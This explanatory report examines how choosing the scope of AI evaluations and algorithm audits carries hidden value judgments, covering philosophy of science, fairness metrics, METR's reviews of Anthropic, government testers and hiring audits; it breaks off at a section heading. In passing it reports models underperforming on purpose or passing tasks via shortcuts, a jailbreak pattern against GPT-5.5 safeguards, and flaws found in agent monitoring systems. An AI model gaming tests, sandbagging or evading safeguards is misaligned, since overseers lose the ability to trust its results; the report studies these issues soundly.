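# Scoping decisions in AI evaluations as hidden value judgments

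## What an evaluation's scope is and why choosing it involves values

An AI evaluation is a structured test or study of what an AI system does or can do. Developers use evaluations to compare models and to decide whether a model is ready for release, and governments and customers read the results as evidence about safety. An evaluation's scope is the set of harms, languages, people and conditions of use that it covers. Every evaluation leaves some out, so whoever chooses the scope also decides which problems can show up in the results.

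For example, a leaderboard on Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models, compares language models on safety and lets visitors tick boxes marked "Ethics", "Fairness", "Privacy" and "Non-toxicity". Abdu and Jacobs (2026), in *AI Evaluation and the Standards Metaphor*, cite it as one of many cases in which a technical score stands in for a broad social goal. Somebody chose the test questions behind each score, including the language they are in and the groups of people they mention. A model could score well on "Fairness" and still treat a group badly if none of the questions mention that group.

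### The parts of a scope

A system card is the document a developer publishes with a model, reporting its tests, safeguards and known limits. An audit is an evaluation meant to hold a system or its owner to a stated standard, such as a law against discrimination in hiring. An evaluation is first-party when the system's developer or owner does it and third-party when an outside body does. In practice, people use these terms more loosely. In *Assessing AI*, a survey for the Center for Democracy and Technology (a US civil liberties nonprofit), Bogen (2025) notes that "auditing" usually implies some independence, but that what other people call evaluation can involve nearly the same techniques.

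An invented example illustrates the four parts of a scope. Suppose a company tests a customer-service chatbot by sending it 1,000 insulting messages in English and counting the abusive replies. The harm in scope is abusive language, so the test doesn't count bad advice or leaked personal data. The only language is English. The people in scope are the customers the messages imitate, perhaps all of them adults. The conditions of use are single messages sent to the model without the company's filters or the long, irritable conversations that real customers have. Changing any of these could change the failure rate, which is the share of test cases in which the system does what the test counts as harmful.

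Scopes also differ in how open they are to surprises. Bogen arranges them on a range with four rough stages.

| Stage | What the evaluators look for | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Exploratory | Any harm they can find, with known risks only as a starting point | Open-ended red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to see what goes wrong |
| Structured | Harms on an existing list | A public red-teaming event at the DEFCON hacker conference, with 21 set categories |
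| Focused | One harm, often by several methods | A study of a system's effect on elections |
| Specific | One harm, by one set metric or requirement | A technical test of a model's toxicity |

Evaluators have good reasons to choose a narrow scope. A number that crosses an agreed threshold can force a repair or keep a product off the market, which a long list of worries rarely does. Exploratory work costs more, and critics can easily dismiss it as unrigorous because it lacks controlled samples. It also gives an organisation a lot of room to avoid the topics most awkward for its own products, so a broad evaluation is not necessarily candid. But Bogen warns that evaluators who settle on a specific metric too early can overlook harms that nobody has yet thought to measure.

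An evaluation's independence is separate from its breadth, since a developer can explore its own system widely and an outside body can run one narrow test. Bogen judges independence by who controls the choice of systems, the questions evaluators may ask and the release of the findings. If a third-party evaluator may ask only the developer's questions, the scope is effectively first-party.

### How much evidence is enough

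Philosophers of science have long argued over whether scientists can work without making value judgments. Two of their arguments are relevant to evaluation. One is about how much evidence is enough to accept a conclusion, and the other is about which questions are worth asking.

Rudner (1953) argued in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* that scientists make value judgments when they accept hypotheses. No amount of evidence verifies a hypothesis completely, so a scientist who accepts one has to decide that the evidence is strong enough. The strength required depends on how bad a mistake would be. In Rudner's example, accepting that a drug does not contain a lethal quantity of a toxic ingredient requires stronger evidence than accepting that a batch of belt buckles is free of defects, because a mistake about the drug could kill someone.

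Let *p* be the probability that the hypothesis is true, *G* the gain from acting on it if it is true, and *L* the loss from acting on it if it is false. Acting on it is better than doing nothing when *pG* is greater than (1 − *p*)*L*, or equivalently when *p* is greater than *L*/(*G* + *L*). If the gain and the loss are equal, the probability has to exceed one half, and if the loss is 99 times the gain, it has to exceed 99 percent. We can estimate *p* from evidence, but not *G* and *L*, which depend on how much the outcomes matter and to whom.

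Inductive risk, a term from the philosopher Carl Hempel, is the chance of being wrong in accepting or rejecting a hypothesis. This report uses the term more broadly to mean the risk of harm from such errors, following *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (Douglas, 2000).

Douglas argues that the need for value judgments arises long before the final verdict. In animal studies of dioxins, a family of toxic pollutants, researchers must choose a level of statistical significance, which is how large a difference in cancer rates they require before they blame the chemical. With a stricter level, they raise fewer false alarms but miss more real cancers, and no single experiment can reduce both errors at once. Someone has to decide whether needless regulation or undetected cancer is worse. An AI evaluator faces the same decision when judging whether 12 abusive replies in 1,000 are few enough.

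### Which questions are worth asking

Douglas separates this from a more direct role for values. Following the philosopher Helen Longino, she lists the selection of problems, the uses of research and the ethical limits on experiments among the places where most people already accept moral and political values. A researcher who picks a problem is deciding what is worth knowing, rather than weighing the consequences of an error.

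Kitcher, in *Organizing Inquiry*, a chapter of *Science, Truth, and Democracy*, puts this decision at the centre of science. Kitcher argues that inquiry seeks significant truths rather than truth of any kind, and that what is significant depends on context. Setting a research agenda therefore requires a standard, and Kitcher proposes "well-ordered science". Science is well ordered when its agenda matches the priorities that representatives of every viewpoint in a society would set after learning what each line of research might deliver, listening to one another's needs and revising their own preferences. Kitcher does not propose actually holding these discussions, and rejects a simple majority vote as a likely "tyranny of the ignorant". Longino observes in *Science and the Common Good* that this ideal puts the agenda and applications of science under public control but not its methods. Keren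 (2013) argues in *Kitcher on Well-Ordered Science* that there is no reason to adopt the ideal. But Keren is objecting to Kitcher's standard, and the problem of choosing questions remains.

The sociologist Scott Frickel and collaborators use the term "undone science" for problems that mainstream research has passed over. *From invited to uninvited participation (and back?)* gives the example of rare diseases, which medical and pharmaceutical researchers neglected until patient associations won attention for them. Low profits and high costs are among the usual reasons for such neglect. According to *Risk, innovation and ignorance production in the field of reproductive biomedicine*, research on a technology's risks is often missing while a much larger body of industry-funded work supports its safety.

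Scoping an AI evaluation mainly means choosing which question to ask, and more evidence or a stricter standard for one question does not answer another. The company with the chatbot could send 100,000 insulting messages instead of 1,000 and require a far lower failure rate. It would then know much more about how the chatbot handles abuse in English, but nothing more about how it handles abuse in Spanish or whether it leaks data.

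Using the English result as a guide to Spanish also carries inductive risk. The chatbot may behave differently in the two languages, and the error would harm Spanish-speaking customers. Longino (1996) makes the general point that data count as evidence for a hypothesis only given background assumptions, so the same data can support different hypotheses in different contexts. A thousand English messages can support "this chatbot is seldom abusive when insulted in English" with few assumptions, but using them to support "this chatbot is safe" requires assumptions about every case that nobody tested.

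### The case for a neutral answer

Rudner found the argument from the choice of question "utterly too frail" to show that values enter scientific method. He reported the standard answer to it, which is that choosing which problem to study comes before the scientific work and is not part of it. He was not fully satisfied with that answer either.

In *The Value-Oriented Bias of Social Inquiry*, the philosopher Ernest Nagel argues that a researcher's interests can determine what they study without determining whether the evidence supports their conclusions. A social scientist may study free markets because they seem precious, just as a physiologist may study how the body keeps its temperature steady because human health seems important. If such motives were enough to bias the results, every science would be biased, including astronomy. Nagel adds that researchers can state results conditionally.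 Economists may never agree on whether a society should guarantee its members against want, but they can still agree that, if this is the aim, a purely competitive economy will not achieve it.

Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, also objects to the argument from inductive risk. He argues that scientists should report the probabilities of hypotheses, rather than accept or reject them, and let other people act on those probabilities. For example, a batch of polio vaccine might be safe enough for a pet monkey but not for a child. Since no single verdict would suit both the vet and the physician, scientists should give them a probability that each can combine with the stakes of their own decision.

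Together, these replies make a strong case that values affect the choice of what to test but not the truth of a modestly stated result. "Of 1,000 insulting messages in English, 12 drew an abusive reply" is equally true whether or not the reader wanted a test in Spanish.

The replies have weak points. Rudner had already objected that scientists who report a probability accept the hypothesis that the probability has that value. Jeffrey denied that they must accept even that, but conceded that the probabilistic view had difficulties that might be fatal to it. Douglas points out that the public treats scientists' statements as authoritative, and that decision-makers never see many of the risks scientists take in choosing methods and sorting data. In *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, Steele agrees with critics that Rudner's argument is flawed, but defends a version of his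 conclusion for scientists who advise governments.

For scoping, though, the more important limit is that these replies defend an answer only when it is reported with its question. The word "safe" in a headline or a leaderboard score labeled only "Fairness" leaves out the question, so the replies don't defend it.

### When the value judgment is hidden

This suggests that a scoping choice is a hidden value judgment if another scope was feasible, the choice put some people's interests above others', and the evaluators neither stated nor justified that choice in their report.

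Feasibility matters because an unavoidable omission reflects a limit of the method, not a preference. Feasibility comes in degrees. A Spanish test is easy for a firm with Spanish-speaking staff and hard for a lone volunteer. The condition about interests excludes purely technical decisions. Choosing between two random samples of the same English messages favours nobody, while testing only in English favours English speakers, whatever the company intended. The condition about reporting comes from the value-free reply. Rudner would have agreed with it, since he held that objectivity requires precision about which value judgments an inquiry makes and might have made. If evaluators state a choice without giving a reason, readers can at least see it and object.

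Value judgments can be hidden without anyone intending to hide them. Nagel thought it healthy for researchers to declare their values but called full declaration close to "a counsel of perfection", because people are unaware of many of their own assumptions. He put more trust in criticism from independent investigators with different commitments, though they can criticize a choice only if it is visible.

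The choice of a fairness metric can meet all three conditions. Suppose a lender receives 100 applications from each of two groups, and 50 people in group A and 20 in group B would repay. A perfectly accurate model would approve exactly those 70 people. This is fair if fairness means that everyone who would repay gets a loan, but unfair if it means equal approval rates, since the model approves 50 percent of group A and only 20 percent of group B. To equalise the rates, the lender would have to turn away people in A who would repay, approve people in B who would default, or both. The choice of metric is part of the scope because it determines which of these outcomes counts as a harm.

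In *Valuation Pipelines in AI*, a post on the Blog of the APA (American Philosophical Association), the philosopher Ricky Mouser describes how researchers choose a fairness metric in practice. Several families of metrics compete, each with its own idea of fairness. Researchers search briefly for the most popular papers, copy their approach and try to beat their numbers, so some metrics succeed for what Mouser calls "(essentially) socially random reasons". Choosing a metric this way is a hidden value judgment because alternatives exist, the choice favours some people over others, and popularity doesn't justify it. Mouser gives a general description and doesn't count papers, so this conclusion applies only to work that fits his description. It wouldn't apply to a paper that explains why it put equal opportunity ahead of equal outcomes.

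### The politics of a metric

Abdu and Jacobs say that readers accept such choices partly because of how companies and governments talk about evaluations. A technical standard, as bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization use the term, is a way of doing something that experts in the subject have settled on by consensus. In other industries the standard comes first, and an evaluation then checks whether a product meets it. In AI, Abdu and Jacobs argue, the evaluation comes first and takes the place of a standard that nobody has agreed on. They call this the "standards metaphor". It makes a test seem neutral, expert and universally applicable, as people expect a standard to be, even though the deliberation that might have justified this impression hasn't happened.

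They argue that the design of an evaluation contains "hidden governance decisions" about whose harms and whose safety matter, which capabilities are important, and which languages, social groups and cultural norms deserve respect. The companies that build and sell AI make many of these decisions. Because new benchmarks appear constantly and experts agree on few of them, a company can also pick the ones that suit it.

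Abdu and Jacobs's essay closely reads company web pages, testimony and policy documents, so it gives good evidence of how people present evaluations but weaker evidence of how often a metaphor changes a regulator's mind. They also describe an innocent reason for using generic tests, which is that a common test makes different systems directly comparable. They do not think formal standards would solve the problem. Industry has captured standards bodies before, and from about the 1980s small consortia of firms sped up standard-setting by skipping wider consultation. Abdu and Jacobs want agreed standards to come before evaluations, and they want procedures that bring the public interest into both.

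### Construct validity and contested concepts

An evaluation's label can suggest a broader scope than the test has. This is a problem of construct validity, the degree to which a test measures the concept it is said to measure. Abdu and Jacobs recall the headlines when GPT-4, an OpenAI model, passed the bar exam, which is not the same as practising law. Similarly, a test of abusive replies in English may measure those replies well, but if it is labelled a test of "toxicity", it has a validity problem because it misses most of what the word covers.

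Some concepts are hard to measure because people disagree about what they mean. *Validating and Refining Measurements for Generative AI Evaluation Via Stakeholder Engagement* (Nguyen, Garcia-Gathright and colleagues, 2026) proposes settling the definition openly before building the test. Evaluators first turn a loose idea into a precise definition. They then build and apply instruments, such as scoring rubrics or automatic classifiers, checking both the definition and the instruments as they go. Researchers often skip the first step, which leaves the definition implicit in code that only specialists can examine. People with no technical training can read and dispute a written definition.

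Nguyen and colleagues tried this with "erasure", a harm that includes denying a group's existence, suffering or particular needs. They took other researchers' definition to six workshops with 23 participants. The participants gave their own definitions and examples, then sorted sample statements into erasure, harmful but not erasure, and not harmful. They largely agreed with the researchers' definition, but they also found gaps in it and disputed some of its boundaries. Such boundaries matter because the researchers' list of patterns includes the view that a group "shouldn't get special treatment", which plenty of people would defend as a principle of fairness. Whether a test should count that view as a harm can't be settled by any scoring method.

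The researchers also made one scoping choice openly. They asked participants to check and refine an existing definition of erasure rather than giving them full authority over it, which put the interest in a reusable measurement ahead of participants' control. They explain that intensive participation at every stage does not scale, whereas a test built on a well-argued definition can be run many times. Because they state their reasoning, readers who disagree with the trade-off can argue against it. Participants could dispute where erasure begins and ends, but the researchers had already chosen erasure as the harm to measure.

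## Who sets the scope of tests on the most capable models

The companies that build the most capable AI models make most of the scoping decisions for tests of those models. They usually make the broadest decisions before any outsider sees the model, and each decision narrows what later ones can cover. A company writes a safety framework naming the risks it will track, describes how each could lead to harm, and picks tests and a threshold. It may then invite outside evaluators before publishing a system card or risk report.

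Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, is a useful example because METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI, has read private versions of Anthropic's safety documents and published reviews of them.

### From a danger to a threshold

A tracked category is a type of risk that a developer's safety framework commits it to test for before release. Anthropic writes its own framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, so it chooses its own categories, which are potential catastrophes such as a model helping someone build a biological weapon. The company's August 2026 Risk Report has sections on "Risks from automated R&D", meaning AI that does the research needed to build better AI, and "Misalignment in high-stakes settings", meaning models that act against their developers' intentions.

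This step excludes discriminatory answers, privacy leaks and bad medical advice. Anthropic can still test for them, but a bad result doesn't count toward the framework's thresholds. The omission is easy to notice because the framework is public. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Goswami and colleagues, 2025), which also includes interviews with developers about their priorities, reports that coverage of bias, privacy and labour practices remains uneven across the industry. In the EU, a code of practice limits developers' choice by listing risks that its signatories must assess.

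A threat model then describes who could cause harm with the system, how, and against whom. METR (2026) reviewed the R&D section of Anthropic's previous report, from February, and described it as an argument about catastrophic risk from Claude Opus 4.6, or a less capable Anthropic model, automating R&D. For example, models could speed up the development of their successors until people can no longer check the results. The argument does not cover harms short of catastrophe, such as researchers losing their jobs to the same models.

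Anthropic also needs a way to tell when the danger is close. In the August report it compared the speed-up of its research with a factor of two. One relevant measure is AECI, the company's version of an index that combines many benchmark results in a single score. METR later estimated that AECI scores have risen about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Other methods gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. So an analyst's choice of method or models can decide whether the result is above or below two.

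Whoever defines the threshold also has to decide whether to count all of the acceleration or only AI's share. METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80 percent of the current acceleration. If progress has doubled in speed and AI accounts for 80 percent of the increase, then by simple arithmetic AI alone has raised the speed to about 1.8 times the old rate.

This is Rudner's problem of how much evidence is enough. When the results are inconclusive, whoever applies the threshold has to weigh a false alarm against a missed warning. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the models it had on July 15 was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. The two judgments are compatible, since an early warning is supposed to come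 before the danger.

A company that sets its own threshold can also change it. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi, 2026) argues that companies should honour their thresholds even in cases they think shouldn't count, because people in a hurry to release a model will find reasons to make exceptions. He accepts that companies must sometimes loosen a rule, since otherwise they would never dare to write a strict one. But he thinks they should need much stronger reasons than they do now, especially when a release is pending.

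### The outside evaluator's task

The company next decides whether to bring in outside evaluators and what to ask of them. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (May 2026) offers one developer's advice on how these evaluators should work.

OpenAI asks evaluators to state what kind of claim a test supports. A test might estimate the most a model can do, check how well its safeguards hold up against attack, or compare several models under the same conditions. OpenAI also asks evaluators to report their budget and describe the harness, which is the software that gives a model its tools, memory and chances to retry. It asks them to look for reasons a score might mislead, such as a model refusing to do the task, having seen the answers in training, or underperforming on purpose. A model can also earn credit through shortcuts. METR first estimated that OpenAI's GPT-5.4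 could complete tasks that take a person about 13 hours, then cut the figure to about 6 hours after human reviewers disqualified successes that relied on shortcuts.

This is good advice, and a report that followed it would reveal a lot about its scope. But OpenAI doesn't ask evaluators to say who chose the claim, who paid for the work or which questions the company ruled out. It leaves open how outsiders should test for misalignment, and it asks them to publish details only as far as security and confidentiality allow.

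One of OpenAI's examples shows why the choice of task matters. Testers at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, attacked the safeguards of GPT-5.5. They found a single attack pattern that drew forbidden cybersecurity content from the model across a set of malicious requests that OpenAI had supplied. That is strong evidence that the safeguards could fail. If the testers had found nothing, they would have shown only that the safeguards held up on the requests OpenAI supplied.

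### Access and the right to publish

Evaluators who can choose their own questions still need enough access to answer them. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models for the pilot project behind METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). Other engagements have been much narrower. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) was based only on the company's internal report, and Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, who wrote it, called it "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have vetoed the review or cut any part of it, but made no redactions.

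METR had far more to work with when it studied how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. Bot Mutiny reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked on the study for eleven weeks between August and October 2026 and held about fifteen interviews with employees. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), METR saw benchmark scores for unreleased models and internal training metrics. It neither asked for nor received access to try those models, and Anthropic could decline individual requests.

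Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on October 15 that the company had started giving a METR team "employee-like access". EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) sets out the terms. Six METR employees have company equipment and workspace, and can use internal tools much as Anthropic's own risk assessors do. Anthropic says it can't veto their findings. It can require redactions within categories agreed in advance, but it decides which material belongs in those categories.

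| METR's work at Anthropic | What METR could see | What Anthropic could hold back |
|---|---|---|
| Review of the misalignment section, published October 2026 | The internal Risk Report only | The whole review or any part of it; it made no redactions |
| Study of research acceleration, August to October 2026 | Scores of unreleased models, training metrics, staff interviews | Any non-public information; it redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative |
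| Embedded team, announced October 2026 | Internal tools, on terms close to those of Anthropic's risk staff | Material that Anthropic places in preset categories |

Evaluators with employee-like access can come across problems nobody asked them to look for, which is hard to do from a finished report. They can also follow a model that staff are already using but the public doesn't know about. In Bogen's terms, the evaluators gain control over the questions, while the company keeps some control over the release of the answers.

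That remaining control matters more as access deepens, because evaluators who see more confidential material have more that they can't publish. Anthropic removed nothing from the light review and a great deal from the deep one. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators could freely share their broadest conclusions about risk but not most of the evidence that had persuaded them. They could disclose that there were redactions and whether their findings depended on them, and they published a table of the important evidence they could and couldn't discuss. Still, as Brinsa reports, METR said that readers had to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal".

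Anthropic said it was removing confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". Sam McCandlish, a co-founder who oversees the company's scaling policy, conceded that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. An earlier case suggests that the company doesn't redact carelessly. METR (2026) examined five redactions in Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 and would have preferred a different label for only one of them. It concluded that publishing the five passages would have done Anthropic some harm without much improving the public's understanding of the risk.

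### What the company publishes

The company writes and edits the document that most readers see. The August report shows this unusually clearly because METR had read both versions. In the public version, according to Brinsa, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not yet doubled the pace. In the private version, its central estimate was a speed-up of just under two times. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but that the true speed-up could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

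The public sentence wasn't false, since it was consistent with the central estimate. But the editing removed the uncertainty, so readers wouldn't know to ask what the company would do if the answer were slightly above two. METR's reviewers could point this out only because Anthropic had shown them the private text.

Outside evaluators sometimes get a document changed. METR published an original and an updated review of the R&D section of the February report, and expected Anthropic to revise the public version as the updated review described. Companies can also influence how much attention a finding gets. Leicht argues in *The AI Eval Political Economy* that developers boost certain results by choosing who gets access and what to feature in system cards, and that they have used "somewhat scary" capability results to their advantage. If that's right, selection doesn't always make a model look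 safer, since an alarming result can advertise the model's power.

### Who pays for outside evaluations

*Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* (2026) measures how much of the published testing comes from outside the developers. The researchers listed every evaluation cited in 75 public system cards for leading models and traced each one to the organisation behind it and that organisation's funders. Of the 519 evaluations they mapped, 68 percent were internal, which leaves about 166 external ones, or roughly two per card. The same few outside organisations appear in the cards of several developers, and some developers fund organisations that help evaluate them. The funding comes from a small set of charitable, corporate and government sources and is more concentrated than would be expected by chance.

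These numbers cover only what companies and funders disclose, so they omit evaluations that a company left out of its card and funders who stayed anonymous. They also give a quick benchmark the same weight as an investigation lasting months. The study is therefore good evidence that disclosed outside evaluation is sparse, but it doesn't show whether developers' money changed any evaluator's conclusions. A similar worry applies when companies commission audits of their own algorithms.

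An evaluator can avoid direct payment and still depend on a developer. METR took no money from Anthropic for the acceleration study, although it accepted free use of the company's models. It still needs Anthropic's permission, but it doesn't need the company's fees, because by August 2026 it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months.

*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff and Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges suggests that METR might have to withdraw from the job if it were held to the rules for financial auditors. Gyges wrote this in September, before Anthropic announced that it would have no veto over the embedded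 team's findings. The criticism about authority still applies, because Anthropic chose to let METR in.

Evaluators have tried to set rules for themselves. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) cites a 2025 proposal from the AI Evaluator Forum for minimum conditions for independent work. The conditions cover access to models, payment that depends on results, and when an evaluator should step aside.

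They also depend on employees willing to talk to them. In October 2026 OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni (Associated Press, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, October 2026). OpenAI cited a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information. The three dispute this and accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was the manner of communicating with METR, and said talking to METR was part of the job. In a letter, the three said they feared the company's communications about the firings had discouraged open disagreement on safety. OpenAI says the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

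The public evidence doesn't show which account is right. Either way, employees now have a reason to be careful about what they tell an outside evaluator, who may need their help to learn which questions to ask.

### Government testers

Governments can test models without a developer's money, but ministers and officials set the scope of those tests too, and in the UK they have changed it. The government founded the AI Safety Institute in 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. It announced then that the institute would concentrate on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech.

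In June 2025 the US Department of Commerce turned the US AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The department told the center to focus on demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons, and to check foreign AI systems for back doors and other hidden threats. It also asked the center to guard against burdensome foreign regulation of American technology, which is as much an industrial aim as a safety one. In December 2025 the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, launched in 2024, became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

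The British decision put some people's interests above others', because people treated badly by biased systems lost a government body that might have tested those systems. But the decision wasn't hidden by the definition in the previous section, since the government announced the change and gave a reason for it, so critics knew what to object to.

The US arrangements for testing models before release are much harder to inspect. An executive order of June 2026 called for a "voluntary framework" under which the government would get access to top models up to 30 days before release, and it disclaimed any licensing requirement. That month, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models until July 1. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, October 2026) describes the outcome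 as licensing in practice. *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (The Information, November 2026) reported that officials had declined to release information about the framework. The government may have good security reasons for keeping some tests secret. But unless it lists at least the broad risks it tests for, outsiders can't tell what a model has passed or what the government chose to ignore.

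Government testers also don't aim to cover everything. *Why AI evaluation regimes are bad* quotes the UK institute's own statement that its evaluations are "not comprehensive assessments of an AI system's safety". The essay objects that such testing reverses the burden of proof, because companies may carry on until somebody shows that a particular system is dangerous, when they ought to show that it is safe. This is mainly an objection to the rules under which evaluators work, which a tester with no power to block a release can't change. But those rules make scope more important, because if a model can be released unless a test finds a problem, a harm that nobody tests for won't stop the release.

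### The case for developer control

Developers have advantages as testers, starting with their knowledge of the system. OpenAI points out that GPT-5.5 does better on long cybersecurity tasks when its harness preserves the relevant context. An outsider who didn't know this could easily underestimate the model. EconoTimes reports that Irene Solaiman of Hugging Face said at a conference in October that access isn't enough without expertise suited to the system. This is a good argument for having developers help evaluators set up their tests, but a weaker one for letting developers choose which harms to test, because knowing how a model works doesn't settle whose safety matters most. Outsiders also find problems that insiders have missed. According to METR, outside testers in separate three-week exercises at Anthropic and OpenAI in 2026 discovered new vulnerabilities in the systems each company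 uses to monitor its own AI agents.

Developers also worry that testing will spread dangerous details. Anthropic says that some safety information could help malicious actors and that some, such as how much computing power it uses, is commercially sensitive. Evaluators are plausible targets for theft. In March 2026 attackers stole a key that METR used to run public models, and in May others probed its systems and tried to reach internal data. METR (2026) believes the attackers got no sensitive information, but it counted both incidents as near-misses and spent more on security. It already sorts information into six levels of confidentiality (METR, *How we protect confidential information*, 2026), and staff use codenames for the most sensitive projects.

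The risk justifies withholding attack methods, model designs and some results, but rarely the scope of the tests, since "we did not test this model in Hindi" tells a thief or a rival very little. The redactions in METR's acceleration study are a harder case. Anthropic was protecting its commercial position, but if faster AI development is itself the danger, keeping speed-ups from competitors may also make the public safer. Yet the same secrecy makes it hard for the public to judge how great the danger is.

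Outside testing is expensive too. The acceleration study took roughly 27 person-weeks for one question at one company, and a developer that releases several models a year couldn't easily repeat that for every risk. Developers can pay for the testing, but then the evaluator depends financially on its client. Tech Policy Press' *A plan to fund independent assessments of general purpose AI* cites the collapse of Enron, the American energy company, as a warning about such dependence, and calls charitable funding unpredictable and too small to cover the work. It proposes that the leading AI companies pay into a common assessment fund. This could keep most of the cost with the developers while making each evaluator less dependent on the company it tests, provided that the companies don't also run the fund.

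There is also a case for dividing the work. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, holds that outside assessment can complement internal safety work "in appropriate contexts", which leaves open who decides when the context is appropriate. *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?*, by Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues, is more specific. It proposes nine criteria for choosing among four ways to develop an evaluation: a government can do it, hire contractors, fund an outside group through grants, or leave it to the company. On this view, developers may be the right people to build some tests, particularly those that need deep access and rare skills, as long as somebody deals with their interest in a favourable result.

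Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, doubts that anyone is ready to audit the risk of losing control of AI. Companies don't make standard claims about it that an outsider could verify, and researchers have no settled way to measure it. A company might train a model to do well on alignment benchmarks without making it any safer. If Cotra is right, handing the existing tests to an independent body wouldn't solve the problem, because they may be the wrong tests. Cotra proposes making the evidence public so that outside researchers can help work out the standards.

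## Who sets the scope of an algorithm audit

Employers use algorithms to rank job applicants, welfare agencies use them to choose which claims to check for fraud, and social media companies use them to decide which posts to remove. These systems are often much simpler than the models METR tests, but their owners have similar control over who audits them and what the auditors may examine.

The owner of an algorithm typically hires a consultancy, a law firm or a team of academics to audit it, and agrees the scope with them. According to The Markup's *Can Auditing Eliminate Bias from Algorithms?* (2021), nondisclosure agreements cover nearly all of the resulting reports, and auditors have no common standard for what an audit must include. Many owners would rather not know what an audit would find. Cathy O'Neil, who founded the auditing firm ORCAA, said she most often loses a job because lawyers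 fear she will find a problem the company can't fix, and the company will then lose "plausible deniability".

### What the owner and the auditor have to agree on

Auditors have to decide where the system begins and ends. *Making Algorithms Public* (Geiger, Tandon and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a coin toss. It is very hard to make a biased coin, but a person with quick hands can toss an ordinary one unfairly. An auditor who tests only the coin will therefore find nothing wrong, even if watching the person might have exposed a cheat. Neither check shows whether tossing a coin was a fair way to decide the matter. In a hiring audit, the scoring model is the coin, and the boundary may exclude the employer who sets the pass mark and the applicants who give up halfway.

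Auditors also need a standard and a list of groups to compare. Those who audit American hiring tools can borrow the four-fifths rule from the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces employment discrimination law. A tool breaks the rule if one group's pass rate is less than four-fifths of the highest group's rate. The EEOC calls this a rule of thumb, not a legal definition of discrimination.

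The result can depend on how the auditor draws the groups. Suppose 100 people from each of four groups apply for a job, and a tool passes these shares of them:

| | White applicants | Black applicants | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 50% | 60% | 55% |
| Women | 60% | 30% | 45% |
| All | 55% | 45% | 50% |

Women pass at 82 percent of the men's rate, and Black applicants at 82 percent of the white applicants' rate, so the tool satisfies the rule on both comparisons. But Black women pass at only half the rate of white women or Black men. An auditor will notice this only if somebody decided to compare all four combinations of race and gender.

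The contract also determines who may read the findings. Rumman Chowdhury, founder of the auditing firm Parity, told The Markup that she had declined audits that companies insisted on reviewing before publication.

### Audits without the owner's consent

Some auditors don't ask permission, and their method goes back to the American civil rights movement. Researchers sent actors of different races, with similar incomes and the same script, to enquire about the same kinds of housing. Landlords rejected the Black actors more often and quoted them higher rents on average.

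Outside auditors of algorithms can pick their own question and publish the answer, but they can study only what they can get data on. According to Stanford HAI's *Radical Proposal*, some companies have used anti-hacking laws and civil suits to stop auditors from gathering it. Outside auditors also depend on public attention to bring about change, and the researcher Deborah Raji told The Markup that some problems attract it more easily than others. People can see at once why it is unfair for a camera to misread darker faces, but bias in an algorithm that sets interest rates is harder to explain. Outside auditors may therefore neglect dull systems that do a lot of damage.

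The usual labels don't reliably tell readers what kind of audit they are looking at. *Who Audits the Auditors?* (Costanza-Chock, Raji and Buolamwini, 2022) calls an audit "third-party" only if the auditor has no contract with the system's owner, and "second-party" if the owner hired the auditor. *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) gives the 2018 assessment of Facebook in Myanmar as an example of a third-party audit, although Facebook itself commissioned it from a nonprofit. *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability* (Goodman and Trehu, German Marshall Fund) treats the same assessment as a self-audit.

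### Four audits and what they left in dispute

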